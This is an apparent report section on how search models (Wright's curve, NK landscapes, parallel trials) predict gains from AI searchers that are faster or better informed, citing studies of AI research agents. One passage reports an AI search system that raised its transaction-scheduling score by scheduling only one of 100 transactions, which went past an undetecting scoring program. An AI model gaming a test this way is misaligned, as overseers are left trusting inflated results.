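Many records do not necessarily mean fast improvement. Suppose a solution has 10,000 equally important components with an average score of 0.5. Each refinement raises one component's score by 0.25 on average, so 145 records raise the overall average by less than 0.004. In Muth's simplest pool, by contrast, about seven records in 1,000 trials cut the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.001. Yin and Wang's results are therefore evidence about how often improvements happen, but not about the slope of the performance curve.

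Improvements varied greatly in size in contests of this kind. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 14 years of online programming contests in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. They found 16 successful tweaks of the current best entry for every successful leap, and the results of leaps varied much more than those of tweaks. If openness mostly adds tweaks, 2.3 times as many records could bring much less than 2.3 times the improvement.

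Record counts are also a poor guide to how much components interact. In Muth's model, the expected count is the same for easy and hard problems. It would also be the same here if each refinement redrew a whole cluster of linked components, regardless of the cluster's size. Two products could then have the same number of records but very different improvement exponents.

Yin and Wang's model has no interactions between components, so a better component always improves the whole solution and refinement never leads to a local peak. In the contests that Miu and colleagues studied, entries became less diverse over time as people concentrated on refining the best ones. On a rugged landscape, everyone would then be climbing toward the same peak, and no one would be searching for a higher one.

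## What the models predict when the searcher is only faster

Suppose a searcher makes 1,000 trials in the time people take to make one, but proposes them in the same way, so each trial is no more likely to succeed. How much this speed helps depends on the model. The figures below are calculations from the models, not measurements of real searchers, unless they are attributed to a named study.

### A thousand times as many trials

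In the design-structure model, cost is proportional to trials^(−α), where α = 1/(γd*). Multiplying the cumulative number of trials by S therefore divides the cost by S^α.

| γd* | Improvement exponent α | Cost divided by, if S = 10 | Cost divided by, if S = 1,000 | Cost divided by, if S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |

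The same thousandfold increase makes one product 1,000 times cheaper but only halves the cost of another. Wright's data on airplanes are close to the middle row.

The exponent is uncertain because engineers usually measure it against output rather than trials. Some of the savings on Wright's curve came from workers gaining practice and from spreading set-up time over more airplanes, and faster trials would not produce those savings. On the other hand, if trials grew only as the square root of output, the exponent against trials would be 2/3 instead of 1/3, and 1,000 times as many trials would divide the cost by 100.

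Three other features of real products would reduce the gain. The first is a minimum cost. If a product costs $100 and can never cost less than $20, a thousandfold increase with α = 1/3 cuts the $80 above the minimum to $8, so the product costs $28 instead of the $10 it would cost with no minimum.

A bottleneck can also slow improvement. The earlier product costs $100 after 1,000 trials, with $90 from components that have an exponent of 1 and $10 from a bottleneck with an exponent of 1/4. After a million trials it costs $1.87, nearly all of it from the bottleneck. An engineer who extended the slope at 1,000 trials would have predicted 17 cents.

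The third is a slow start. The full formula that McNerney and colleagues derive is

cost = starting cost × (1 + t/t₀)^(−α),

where t is the number of trials and t₀ is roughly the number needed before the power law sets in. Products with more components have a larger t₀. If people have made only a hundredth of t₀ trials and α is 1/3, a thousandfold increase divides the cost by 2.2 instead of 10, because the first hundredfold increase only takes them to the end of the slow start.

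### The first fast year

A searcher who becomes 1,000 times faster still needs time to accumulate 1,000 times as many trials. Suppose the cumulative number of trials has been growing by 10% a year. At the old speed, next year's trials would add a tenth of the existing total. At 1,000 times that speed, they add 100 times the existing total, so after a year the cumulative number is 101 times as large.

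Cost then falls by 79% in one year, which would have taken about 48 years at the old pace. For the table, we assume that trials per year keep growing by 10% after the speed-up and that the product cost $100 before it.

| Year after the speed-up | Cumulative trials, compared with before | Cost at the end of the year | Fall during the year | Years of earlier progress in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
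| 1 | 101 times | $21.50 | 79% | 48 |
| 2 | 211 times | $16.80 | 22% | 8 |
| 3 | 332 times | $14.40 | 14% | 5 |
| 5 | 612 times | $11.80 | 9% | 3 |
| 10 | 1,595 times | $8.60 | 5% | 2 |

The yearly fall in cost eventually returns to 3.1%, the rate before the speed-up. By then the product costs a tenth of what it would have without the speed-up, a lead of about 72 years. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes in the first year.

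This large jump is consistent with diminishing returns. In an ordinary year the searcher would have saved about $3.10, and in the first fast year it saves $78.50. That is 25 times as much from 1,000 times as many trials, so the average trial saves only a fortieth of what it used to. The jump is large because the fast searcher makes as many trials every 3.7 days as people have made in the product's whole history. It halves the cost in 26 days and halves it again in another 204, but the third halving takes nearly four years.

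The figure of 48 years does not depend on α, but the fall in cost does. The cost would fall by 99% if γd* were 1 and by 37% if γd* were 10. If trials had been growing by 30% a year, the first fast year would cut the cost by 85%, but that would equal only 22 years of earlier progress, because earlier progress would have been faster.

### When something else improves the pool

A faster searcher gets a similar one-time gain in Evenson and Kislev's model of crop breeding. In the earlier example, breeders who make one trial a year stay about 23 tonnes above the pool's minimum, which rises by 1 tonne a year. With 1,000 trials a year they would stay about 92 tonnes above it. The extra 69 tonnes equals 69 years of progress, but after that gain yields would again grow by 1 tonne a year.

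The outcome is very different if the trials themselves improve the pool. In the textbook version of Kortum's model, researchers learn from each success where to look for more advanced designs, so the success rate stays at about one trial in 12. A searcher who made 12 trials a year would raise productivity by 10% a year. One who made 12,000 would find 1,000 such improvements, and productivity would grow by a factor of more than 10^41 in a year. No real technology could do that, so the assumption that learning keeps up with trials must fail at some speed, which the model doesn't specify.

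### The same peak, sooner

In the NK model, a local searcher stops at a local peak, and searching faster does not change which peak it reaches. A firm that would have taken a year to reach its peak gets there in under nine hours if it searches 1,000 times faster. After that, no single change improves its design.

Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, found that the height of the final peak depends on the landscape and on the rule for choosing among helpful changes. Their formulas predict that on a fully random landscape with 100 components, a greedy walk, which always takes the best available change, ends on average above 99.6% of all designs, compared with 99.4% for a walk that picks helpful changes at random. A faster searcher can more easily make the extra trials that the greedy rule requires at each step, but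 the final peak is only slightly higher.

A faster searcher might also be able to use a very slow rule, the "reluctant" walk, which always takes the smallest available improvement. Nowak and Krug found that when interactions ran between randomly chosen components, reluctant walks could end higher than greedy ones, though only for some amounts of interaction. With 256 components, these walks could take several times 256 steps, and trying all 256 neighbours before each step would require more than 100,000 trials.

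### Starting again from other designs

The simplest way to use the remaining trials is to restart the search repeatedly from new random designs and keep the best peak found. With 1,000 times as many trials, a firm can make 1,000 searches instead of one.

The gain depends on how much peaks differ in height. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) reports heights close to a normal distribution on landscapes built from the NK model. For the best of n draws from a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

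(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

standard deviations above the mean. This is 3.2 for 1,000 searches and 4.9 for a million. If peaks average 100 points with a standard deviation of 5, one search reaches 100 on average, the best of 1,000 reaches 116 and the best of a million reaches 124. The first thousandfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds 8.

The figure for a million is less reliable. The 2007 measurements used about 2,000 walks on each landscape, too few to show whether peaks as rare as one in a million also follow the normal curve. A small landscape may not even have a million peaks. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2016) uses an NK landscape with 16 components and K = 5 that has 296 peaks. Its average local peak has 81% of the best design's performance, and its average design has 60%, so one search gets about halfway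 from an average design to the best. If all peaks were equally easy to reach, 1,000 searches would have about a 97% chance of finding the best design.

Adding components soon cancels this advantage. Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues (2008), in *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks*, counted every peak on small landscapes. With K = 6, landscapes with 16 components had 460 peaks on average, and those with 18 had 994. If the number of peaks kept growing at that rate, 1,000 times as many searches would make up for only about 18 additional components.

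Restarts do somewhat better than these calculations suggest. Ochoa and colleagues also found that higher peaks tend to have larger basins of attraction, meaning that a greedy search ends at them from more starting designs. A random start is therefore more likely to lead to a high peak than to a low one.

### More improvements

A faster searcher makes more improvements, but how many more depends on whether each trial is a new random draw or a refinement of the best design. The table uses the random-draw formula for the first case and Yin and Wang's n/ln n for refinement with an endless supply of components.

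| Trials | Records from random draws | Records from refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 1,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 17 | about 620,000 |

A thousandfold increase brings seven more records in one case and more than 600,000 in the other, though many records may not make the product much better.

Even with so many records, luck could leave two equally fast searchers with very different totals. In Yin and Wang's model, the standard deviation of the number of records is roughly the average divided by √(ln n), which is 33% of the average after 10,000 trials and 25% after 10 million. If records were independent events, the standard deviation for an average of 620,000 records would be only about 0.1% of that average.

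If each trial is a random draw, searching faster shortens the wait for a record only temporarily. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains that the chance that a new batch of trials contains a record equals the batch's share of all trials so far. If cumulative trials grow by 10% a year, each year has a 9% chance of containing a record. In the thousandfold speed-up example, the chance is 99% in the first fast year, 52% in the second and 36% in the third, and it eventually returns to 9%.

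The best design is also equally likely to be any of the draws, so after a year of searching at a steady pace it is six months old on average, whether the searcher made 1,000 draws or a million.

Krug describes a case in which more trials were not enough to explain how often records were set. The statistician Mark Yang tried to explain the frequency of Olympic records by growth in the population athletes come from, which he put at about 8% between Games. By Krug's formula, that growth would produce a new record in a given event at only about 7% of Games, but Yang found that records were much more frequent. Later researchers used a model in which the athletes themselves also improve.

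### Trials that need physical tests

A searcher may think 1,000 times faster without being able to test any faster. Suppose a bicycle builder spends eight hours designing and making each new version and two hours riding it. If designing and making the bicycle takes 29 seconds, the ride still takes two hours, so each trial takes about a fifth as long as before. Designing and making it even faster can't make the builder more than five times as fast as at the start.

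In general, if tests take up a share f of each trial's time and everything else becomes S times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/S).

The table uses S = 1,000, α = 1/3 and past growth of 10% a year, as before.

| Share of each trial spent on tests | Overall speed-up | Fall in cost in the first year | Years of earlier progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6% | 2 |
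| 20% | 5 times | 13% | 4 |
| 1% | 91 times | 54% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 73% | 41 |
| None | 1,000 times | 79% | 48 |

Tests that took 20% of the time before the speed-up reduce the first year's progress from 48 years' worth to about four. Even tests that took 1% of the time cut the 48 years in half. Nobody would have worried about such a small share before the speed-up, so data on how people spend their time may be a poor guide to what will limit a much faster searcher.

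Money can also limit the number of trials. In Evenson and Kislev's model, if a breeder works faster but still pays the same amount per trial, further trials stop being worth their cost at about the same yield as before, and the breeder only reaches that yield sooner.

### Trials made at the same time

A builder who cannot shorten the two-hour ride can hire more riders and test many bicycles at once, but then cannot use the result of one test to design the other bicycles in the batch.

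When the searcher draws at random from a fixed pool, the best of 1,000 draws is equally good on average whether the searcher makes them one after another or all at once.

When a design has several components, the value of parallel trials depends on how the searcher uses the results. Suppose a product has ten independent components, each at its maximum cost of $1, and γ is 1. The searcher makes 1,000 trials at once, or about 100 for each component. A searcher who keeps only the best new design improves one component, and the total cost falls from $10 to about $9. A searcher who combines the best version of every component reduces the total to about 10 cents. Combining them is riskier if the components interact, because the brakes that worked best with the old wheels may not work with the new ones.

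Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, proved a limit for searchers that do not combine designs. Their searcher works in rounds of λ trials each. Every trial changes one earlier design, without favouring any component or setting, and uses only the results of earlier rounds. With near certainty for large N, finding a particular design among N two-way choices takes at least

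(cλN / ln λ) or about (N ln N) trials, whichever is larger.

The constant c is at least 1/60. Dividing the total number of trials by λ, the number run in parallel, gives the number of rounds. With 10,000 components, the minimum is about 92,000 rounds for one trial at a time and 92 rounds for 1,000 at a time, so the first thousandfold increase in parallel trials might cut the number of rounds a thousandfold. For a million trials at a time, the minimum is still 12 rounds. Once λ is large, squaring it only halves the minimum.

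The limit also applies to finding any local peak, even on some landscapes with exponentially many peaks. It is a lower bound, so real searchers may need many more rounds. It does not cover searchers that combine designs, such as the one that cut the cost to 10 cents in a single round.

The useful number of parallel trials depends on the problem. Lehre and Sudholt also studied a design whose N components must be corrected in a fixed order. A searcher running one trial at a time needs roughly N² trials, because only one component is worth changing at any moment and the searcher does not know which. Running up to about N trials in parallel shortens the search in proportion to the number of trials. Beyond that, at least one trial in each round usually finds the next correct change, and further trials mostly repeat it.

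### Evidence from groups of searchers

Simulations of groups show that parallel trials can speed up a search in proportion to the number of searchers, and that this gain can be lost. *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (Fontanari, 2015) simulates searchers that each change one of 12 components at random and keep the change whether or not it helps. A single searcher needs about 4,600 trials to find the best of the 4,096 designs. Adding independent searchers shortens the search in proportion to their number until there are several thousand of them. For 16 components, Reia and Fontanari calculate that the limit is about 71,000 searchers. The limit is so high because each searcher explores so inefficiently that searchers rarely duplicate one another's work.

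Fontanari then let searchers copy the best member of the group, one component at a time. On a landscape with a single peak, a group of five that copied as often as possible needed a fiftieth as many total trials as independent searchers. But on a landscape with 53 peaks, groups of more than 12 that copied in 80% of their trials failed to find the best design in the simulations, because copying kept returning everyone to the same local peak. Fontanari suggests copying less often as the group grows.

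Sharing brought more records in the contests that Yin and Wang studied, but Fontanari's results show that it can hinder the search on a rugged landscape. The effect also depends on who copies whom. Reia and Fontanari found that groups of 125 searchers escaped local peaks more easily when they were organised in closely linked clusters than when their links were random.

In *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) tested the effect of group size in a simulation where inventions become parts of later inventions. Groups of one, two, four or eight agents began with only a NAND circuit, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 1. In each round, every agent wired existing circuits together at random. The group then pooled any circuit that did something new or did an old job with fewer parts. The 16 goals ranged from a circuit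 that reverses its input to one that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Each run ended when the group met all the goals or after 100,000 rounds.

| Agents | Runs | Runs that met all 16 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 19 | 11 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 |

Suyama and Sato concluded that larger groups are faster but that each additional agent contributes less. One possible reason they give is that an agent may find a circuit so efficient that the others cannot improve on it. Their results for individual runs suggest that this decline in contribution was small. Four agents working for 100,000 rounds make 400,000 trials, as do eight agents working for 50,000. Within that many trials, the groups of four met all the goals in 11 of 19 runs, and the groups of eight did so in 10 of 20.

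The paper inconsistently describes improvements to existing circuits as proportional to group size and as proportional to its square root, which would make eight agents either 8 times or 2.8 times as productive as one. Either way, results for eight agents are weak evidence of how 1,000 would perform, because Lehre and Sudholt's limit could matter much more at that size.

### What a thousandfold increase gives in each model

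| Model | Gain from 1,000 times as many trials | What stops or slows the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a fixed pool | About 7 more records; cost divided by 10 if γ is 3 | Better draws become rarer; lowest possible cost |
| Pool that basic research improves steadily | One-time gain of 69 tonnes in the crop example | The pace of basic research |
| Design-structure model | Cost divided by 1,000, 10 or 2 if γd* is 1, 3 or 10 | Bottleneck components; lowest possible cost |
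| NK model, one local search | The same peak, 1,000 times sooner | No single change helps at a local peak |
| NK model, restarts | Best peak about 3.2 standard deviations above the average peak | High peaks are rare |
| Refinement with endless components | About 620,000 records instead of 1,100 | Supply of components that nobody has improved yet |
| Any of these, if tests take 20% of the time | At most 5 times as many trials in the same time | Time needed for tests |
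| Parallel trials by blind changes to one design | Up to 1,000 times fewer rounds at first, then far less | Each round has to wait for the results of the last |

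## What changes when the searcher also chooses better trials

The search models leave out most of what engineers know. Muth's searcher draws at random, and the factory in the design-structure model picks a component without information about which one is limiting improvement. A searcher who understands the product can do better in four ways, and each changes a different quantity in the models.

| Change | Quantity it alters | Bicycle example |
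|---|---|---|
| Knowing which proposals are likely to work | Success rate per trial, or component difficulty γ | Skipping alloys that are known to crack |
| Predicting results instead of testing | Trials per year | Simulating the brakes instead of riding |
| Changing several components together | Which designs are local peaks | Fitting disc brakes with matching wheels, frame and fork |
| Separating components by redesign | Design complexity d* | Adding a standard mount that takes any brake |

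### A higher success rate or a better exponent

A searcher's knowledge can have the same effect as running trials faster, or it can change the improvement exponent. Suppose a product has a γd* of 6 and one blind trial in 100 now succeeds. Halving the product's cost makes success 64 times as rare for a blind searcher. One informed searcher succeeds ten times as often as a blind one at every cost. A second starts no better than a blind searcher but has a γd* of 3, so halving the cost makes its successes only 8 times as rare. The table shows the average number of trials each searcher needs for one success.

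| Cost, compared with now | Blind search, γd* = 6 | Ten times the success rate, γd* = 6 | Same starting rate, γd* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Half | 6,400 | 640 | 800 |
| A quarter | 410,000 | 41,000 | 6,400 |
| A tenth | 100 million | 10 million | 100,000 |

Succeeding ten times as often has the same effect as making ten times as many trials. In the long run, it makes this product about 32% cheaper than blind search would, and that percentage stays the same as the search continues. The advantage of the lower γd* keeps growing as the cost falls. The success rate is 8 times that of blind search when the cost reaches half its starting level, and 1,000 times when it reaches a tenth.

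A thousandfold increase in trials divides the cost by 3.2 if γd* is 6 and by 10 if it is 3. With γd* at 6, dividing the cost by 10 through speed alone would take a millionfold increase in trials. Combining a thousandfold increase in trials with a tenfold increase in their success rate would divide it by only 4.6.

Knowledge can lower γ because γ describes the proposals actually made, not every design that could exist. In the extreme case, an engineer's proposals always cost between half and twice what the present design costs. Successful proposals then never become rarer, and cost falls by a steady percentage per trial until it nears a physical limit.

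### What knowledge has added so far

Recent experiments with AI systems show that knowledge gives a searcher a clear head start. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed two language-model agents that designed machine-learning experiments for detecting collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Random choices reached 0.965 after 50 experiments and 0.975 after 100.

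The agents then slowed down. They needed 500 experiments to reach 0.990, so ten times as many trials cut their shortfall from 1.5% to 1.0%. Li fitted power laws with an exponent of 0.11 for the agents and 0.77 for random search. These exponents describe how fast each search approached its own estimated ceiling, which was lower for random search, so they are not comparable with α. Li also gives 0.9245 as the best validation score found, which does not match the higher figures, so the comparison needs caution.

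Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether agents also learn from their trials. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write a program, test it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. It wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that scored 0.842 on average, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast. But when Smith compared ten versions of this procedure with independent attempts by the same language model, seven did no better. The full procedure did worse and processed 7 to 8 times as much text.

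Smith concludes that such agents sample from what they learned in training instead of reasoning their way to new knowledge. If so, they resemble Muth's searcher with an unusually good pool to draw from. But the evidence comes mostly from one task, and the most successful version saw its previous attempt, so feedback was of some use.

New knowledge from outside can improve the pool, as basic research did in Evenson and Kislev's crop model. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that searches the scientific literature before it proposes changes to a program. On a circle-packing task, the best score was 2.981 with the literature search and 2.735 without it, and the system reached its best score in the fourth generation of programs instead of the tenth. On a molecular prediction task, the literature search raised the best score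 from 0.797 to 0.815. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also reports that a more capable language model often reached better scores in fewer steps.

### Predicting before testing

Prediction helps most when physical tests limit the number of trials. The earlier bicycle builder spent eight hours designing each bicycle and two hours riding it, so designing 1,000 times faster made the builder only five times as fast overall. Suppose the builder now also runs a one-minute simulation of each design and rides only the best tenth. The builder can then evaluate designs about 45 times as fast as at the start.

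How much the screening helps depends on what share of the good designs it keeps. If it keeps all of them, the builder finds improvements 45 times as fast as at the start, and if it keeps half, 22 times as fast. A simulation that ranked designs at random would keep only a tenth of the good ones, and the builder would do slightly worse than by riding every design. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites models by Agrawal and colleagues in which AI ranks candidates this way before expensive tests.

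Prediction errors also limit how good the final design can be. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (Kuraś, Michalski and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that repeatedly build variants of earlier prototypes and test them. It proves that such a team eventually settles on a local peak if its tests are right on average and it keeps producing useful variants. If the tests are consistently wrong by up to 1 point, the team may settle on a design that one of its variants would beat by up to 2 points.

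In their simulations, some on NK landscapes, roughly screening ideas before building them helped teams more than allocating tests better. The worst policy was to test every prototype only once, because teams then chose designs that had merely scored well by luck. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that AI systems benefit from evaluating more candidates by prediction only if the predictions are well calibrated.

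Prediction may become harder as a design improves. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) asked language models which of two proposed changes to a machine-learning program would work better. Early in a search, the models were right in 82.8% of the cases where they picked one. Once at least three changes had succeeded, their accuracy fell to 56.9%, although they picked one just as often. Showing them the results of similar past attempts raised this later accuracy to 83.5%.

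By a rough calculation, an agent that picks the better of two proposals with this accuracy would raise the chance that its change helps from 43%, the rate late in these searches, to about 46% without the record of past attempts and 56% with it. The increase to 56% is equivalent to running 30% more trials, which would lower cost by about 8% on Wright's curve. Ji and Ding also ran the method on three tasks, in a total of 4,000 training runs. Agents that compared five proposals before each run ended with better results than agents that ran their next idea without comparing.

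### Changing several components together

A local peak is a design that cannot be improved by changing one component, though changing several at once might improve it. The table shows what happens when a trial may change more than one component on a landscape of 20 components that all affect one another.

| Components a trial may change | Designs within reach | Expected number of local peaks |
|---|---|---|
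| 1 | 20 | 50,000 |
| Up to 2 | 210 | 5,000 |
| Up to 3 | 1,350 | 780 |
| Up to 4 | 6,195 | 170 |

Larger changes remove peaks but give the searcher many more designs to check, so they help most when the searcher knows which components belong together. A bicycle builder who knows that disc brakes need a suitable frame, fork and wheels can ignore nearly all of the 98,415 bicycles four changes away.

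Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, measured the value of such knowledge in a simulation of 100 firms on NK landscapes with 48 components. Firms changed one component at a time until they were stuck. They could then adopt a bundle of settings that several leading firms shared, after comparing how up to ten bundles would work in their own design. Random changes of the same size raised average performance, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.005 over searching alone, and well-chosen bundles added another 0.021. So about four-fifths of the gain came from choosing the right combination, and the rest from moving off the peak.

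People also seem to get stuck less often when they can move between problems. In *On Repeat*, Kagan, Jost and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 638 people, who each played a version of Scrabble and managed an imaginary lemonade stand. For the stand, participants adjusted four features of the product, such as its colour, and four of the market, such as the price. The product and the market were separate landscapes, and most participants earned money according to the lower of their two scores. In the smooth version, each feature had one best value regardless of the others, while in the rugged version the best value depended on other features.

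People who could switch freely between product and market scored 15% to 18% higher on the rugged version than those who had to finish one before starting the other, but switching made no significant difference on the smooth version. Kagan and colleagues found that people who switched explored more widely, especially early on.

| Peak reached on the rugged version | One problem at a time | Free switching |
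|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 52% | 20% |
| Middle | 28% | 56% |
| Best | 20% | 24% |

Switching therefore worked more like a restart than like insight, since it took people off the poorest peak but hardly helped them find the best one. It also had no significant effect on the sum of the two scores, so its value depends on a product being only as good as its weaker half. Even on the smooth version, where people could have set each feature separately, only 15% to 18% reached the best region, so ruggedness was not the only thing that limited them.

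Even informed searchers may fail to find improvements when their design is already close to the best possible one. In the earlier example from Chen and Tang, a firm near the top had to change at least 25 of its 100 components in one trial to improve. There are about 2 × 10^23 ways to choose 25 components from 100.

### Redesigning the product

Redesign changes the landscape rather than how the searcher explores it. As the four-component example showed, removing the right interaction lowers d*, but removing a different one may not change the long-run rate.

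A redesigned product may be worse at first, but a fast searcher can accept that more easily because it makes up the difference sooner. Suppose γ is 1 and engineers lower d* from 6 to 3, but the new version costs $150 where the old one costs $100. If both are already improving at their long-run rates, the new version becomes cheaper once cumulative trials have grown 11-fold. With trials growing by 10% a year, that takes about 25 years, longer than most firms would wait. A searcher running trials 1,000 times as fast would reach that point in 38 days. After a thousandfold increase in cumulative trials, the old version would cost $32 and the new one $15.

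Speed and redesign therefore reinforce each other, but physics limits how much engineers can improve a design. Whitney's argument about machines that carry power applies to any engineer, however capable.

There is little evidence on redesign by AI. Li found that in one task, the choice of architecture, meaning the main parts of a model and how they fit together, accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, while adjustments within an architecture accounted for 6%. Li did not measure whether the better architectures were also easier to improve.

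### Language models on an NK landscape

Karim and Keon tested five language models as searchers in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026). Their NK landscape had four components with 20 settings each, and each component's contribution depended on its own setting and the next component's. A searcher had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 designs. The starting design had a value of 6.87, and the best had a value of 8.76.

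| Searcher | Average value of the final choice |
|---|---|
| Five language models | 7.62 to 7.76 |
| Fixed rule that tries small changes | 7.87 |
| Fixed rule that estimates the value of each setting | 7.93 |

All five models did worse than both simple rules. Three of them used 75% to 94% of their measurements to re-test designs, largely because they ran out of new ones to propose. Another rarely re-tested anything and often chose a design that had scored well once by chance. Results were mixed on two landscapes made from real protein data. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than every fixed rule on one of them, though its lead was uncertain.

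The test was strict on the language models in some ways. Karim and Keon tuned the simplest rule after seeing its results, but they did not tune the language models or give them tools. They also scrambled the names of the protein settings so that the models could not use their knowledge of biology. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well the models plan a search, but not about how much their knowledge would help on a familiar product.

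Language models may do better when they write a program to guide the search. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), a language model received a table of how often different settings of a search method had led to improvements in 300 earlier runs. It used the table to write a program that chose the settings. On 15 NK landscapes with 50 components and K = 2, this program had the highest average result of the methods compared.

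### Whether the gains of AI search flatten

AI systems that improve programs record a score for every trial, so researchers can check directly for diminishing returns. In the records that Ji and Ding studied, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by an average of 0.3%. The expected gain per trial therefore fell about twentyfold.

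Most of that fall came from improvements becoming smaller, not rarer. In Muth's simplest model, by contrast, improvements become rarer but their average percentage size stays the same. The improvements may have shrunk because many scores in machine learning have a maximum, so a program that is already 98% accurate has little left to gain.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three AI search systems 40 times each on five tasks, with up to 200 proposals per run. The table compares the expected result of one run with the best of 40 for one system, EvoX.

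| Task | One run | Best of 40 runs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling work for language models | 26.254 | 26.256 | 0.01% |
| Packing circles into a square | 2.614 | 2.636 | 0.8% |
| Scheduling transactions | 4,255 | 4,386 | 3% |
| Placing points in a triangle | 0.0296 | 0.0352 | 19% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 0.00119 | 0.00182 | 53% |

Running 40 times as many trials improved results by anywhere from almost nothing to 50%. Making each run longer also often stopped helping. On the first task, EvoX did best with 60 proposals per run and the rest of the budget used for new runs. Some of this flattening may reflect a limit on what is possible, since circles packed into a square can only be so large.

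Another system's score on the transaction task rose from 4,766 to 21,277, but the gain was false. Its best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions, and the scoring program did not detect the omission. More trials also give a searcher more chances to find faults in the test.

Other studies found a similar pattern, with exceptions. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that AI research agents made their gains early and usually levelled off after about nine hours, partly because they lost track of their earlier work. This fault lies in the searcher, and better memory might fix it. *FML-bench* (2026) found that some agents gained most at the start while others improved late. The two best agents were almost tied but followed opposite patterns.

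### Shared knowledge and competition

Better choices by each searcher can leave an industry with fewer possibilities later. In Almirall and Tucci's simulation, firms that copied their best neighbour became more alike. Over the last 200 rounds, the share of firms with a design of their own fell from 98% to 84%, compared with a fall from 98% to 92% when firms chose from a shared catalogue of bundles and checked which ones suited them. The two methods had produced equally good designs by round 200, but the catalogue had produced better ones by round 400.

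Variety among firms mattered because the catalogue could contain only combinations that leading firms already used. Industries that began with nearly identical firms ended with a best design worth 0.711, compared with 0.740 for those with the most varied firms. Almirall and Tucci suggest that generative AI could have a similar effect if many firms rely on the same few systems, but their simulation doesn't test this.

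The model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* adds competition. A firm chooses how different the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances, and a successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival replaces its product. AI makes distant combinations easier, which encourages ambitious research. But it also helps rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner and a risky advance earns less. Under certain conditions, automating more research tasks first leads firms to attempt more distant combinations and later to return to safer ones. Knowledge may still grow faster, because the smaller advances come more often.

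*Bridging Distant Ideas* cites mixed evidence on how AI affects what scientists study. Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. But Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew more basic research to proteins whose shapes had been unknown.

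### Landscape or searcher

These results bear on a dispute about why progress slows. One view is that the landscape itself causes the slowing, because better designs are rare and tests take time for everyone. The other is that progress slows mostly because searchers choose trials blindly, so the slowing should weaken as their understanding improves.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, argues for strict limits on what intelligence can add. In the model of Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a searcher picks the best available proposal with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of proposals would help, the chance of success is

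β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk compares a superintelligent searcher, with a β of 0.9, to an ordinary one with a β of 0.1. The superintelligent searcher can succeed at most nine times as often. In simulations on NK landscapes, it finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

| Share of proposals that help | Advantage over a searcher with β = 0.1 | Advantage over a blind searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
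| 10% | 4.8 times | 9 times |
| 1% | 8.3 times | 90 times |
| 0.1% | 8.9 times | 900 times |

The limit of nine depends on the assumption that the ordinary searcher succeeds at least 10% of the time, no matter how rare good proposals become. The searchers in Muth's and McNerney's models have no such minimum success rate, and the advantage over them grows without limit. Luuk's result therefore describes a constant gain in success rate and doesn't rule out a change in the exponent.

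Luuk's argument about tests is stronger. When each test took 100 times as long, even a searcher who always chose the best proposal needed about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can largely avoid this limit.

Luuk names Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the main writers on the other side. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI able to improve itself could reach superintelligence within weeks. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a system could infer a great deal from little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. The example supports both sides. Confirmation took 48 years, but physicists knew from the theory what to look for and avoided many other experiments.

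Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, argue that a landscape's difficulty depends on how it is searched. The changes a searcher can make determine which designs are local peaks, so a different way of searching produces a different landscape. They add that the interaction share κ doesn't show whether interactions help or hurt, or whether components form subsystems that a searcher could improve separately.

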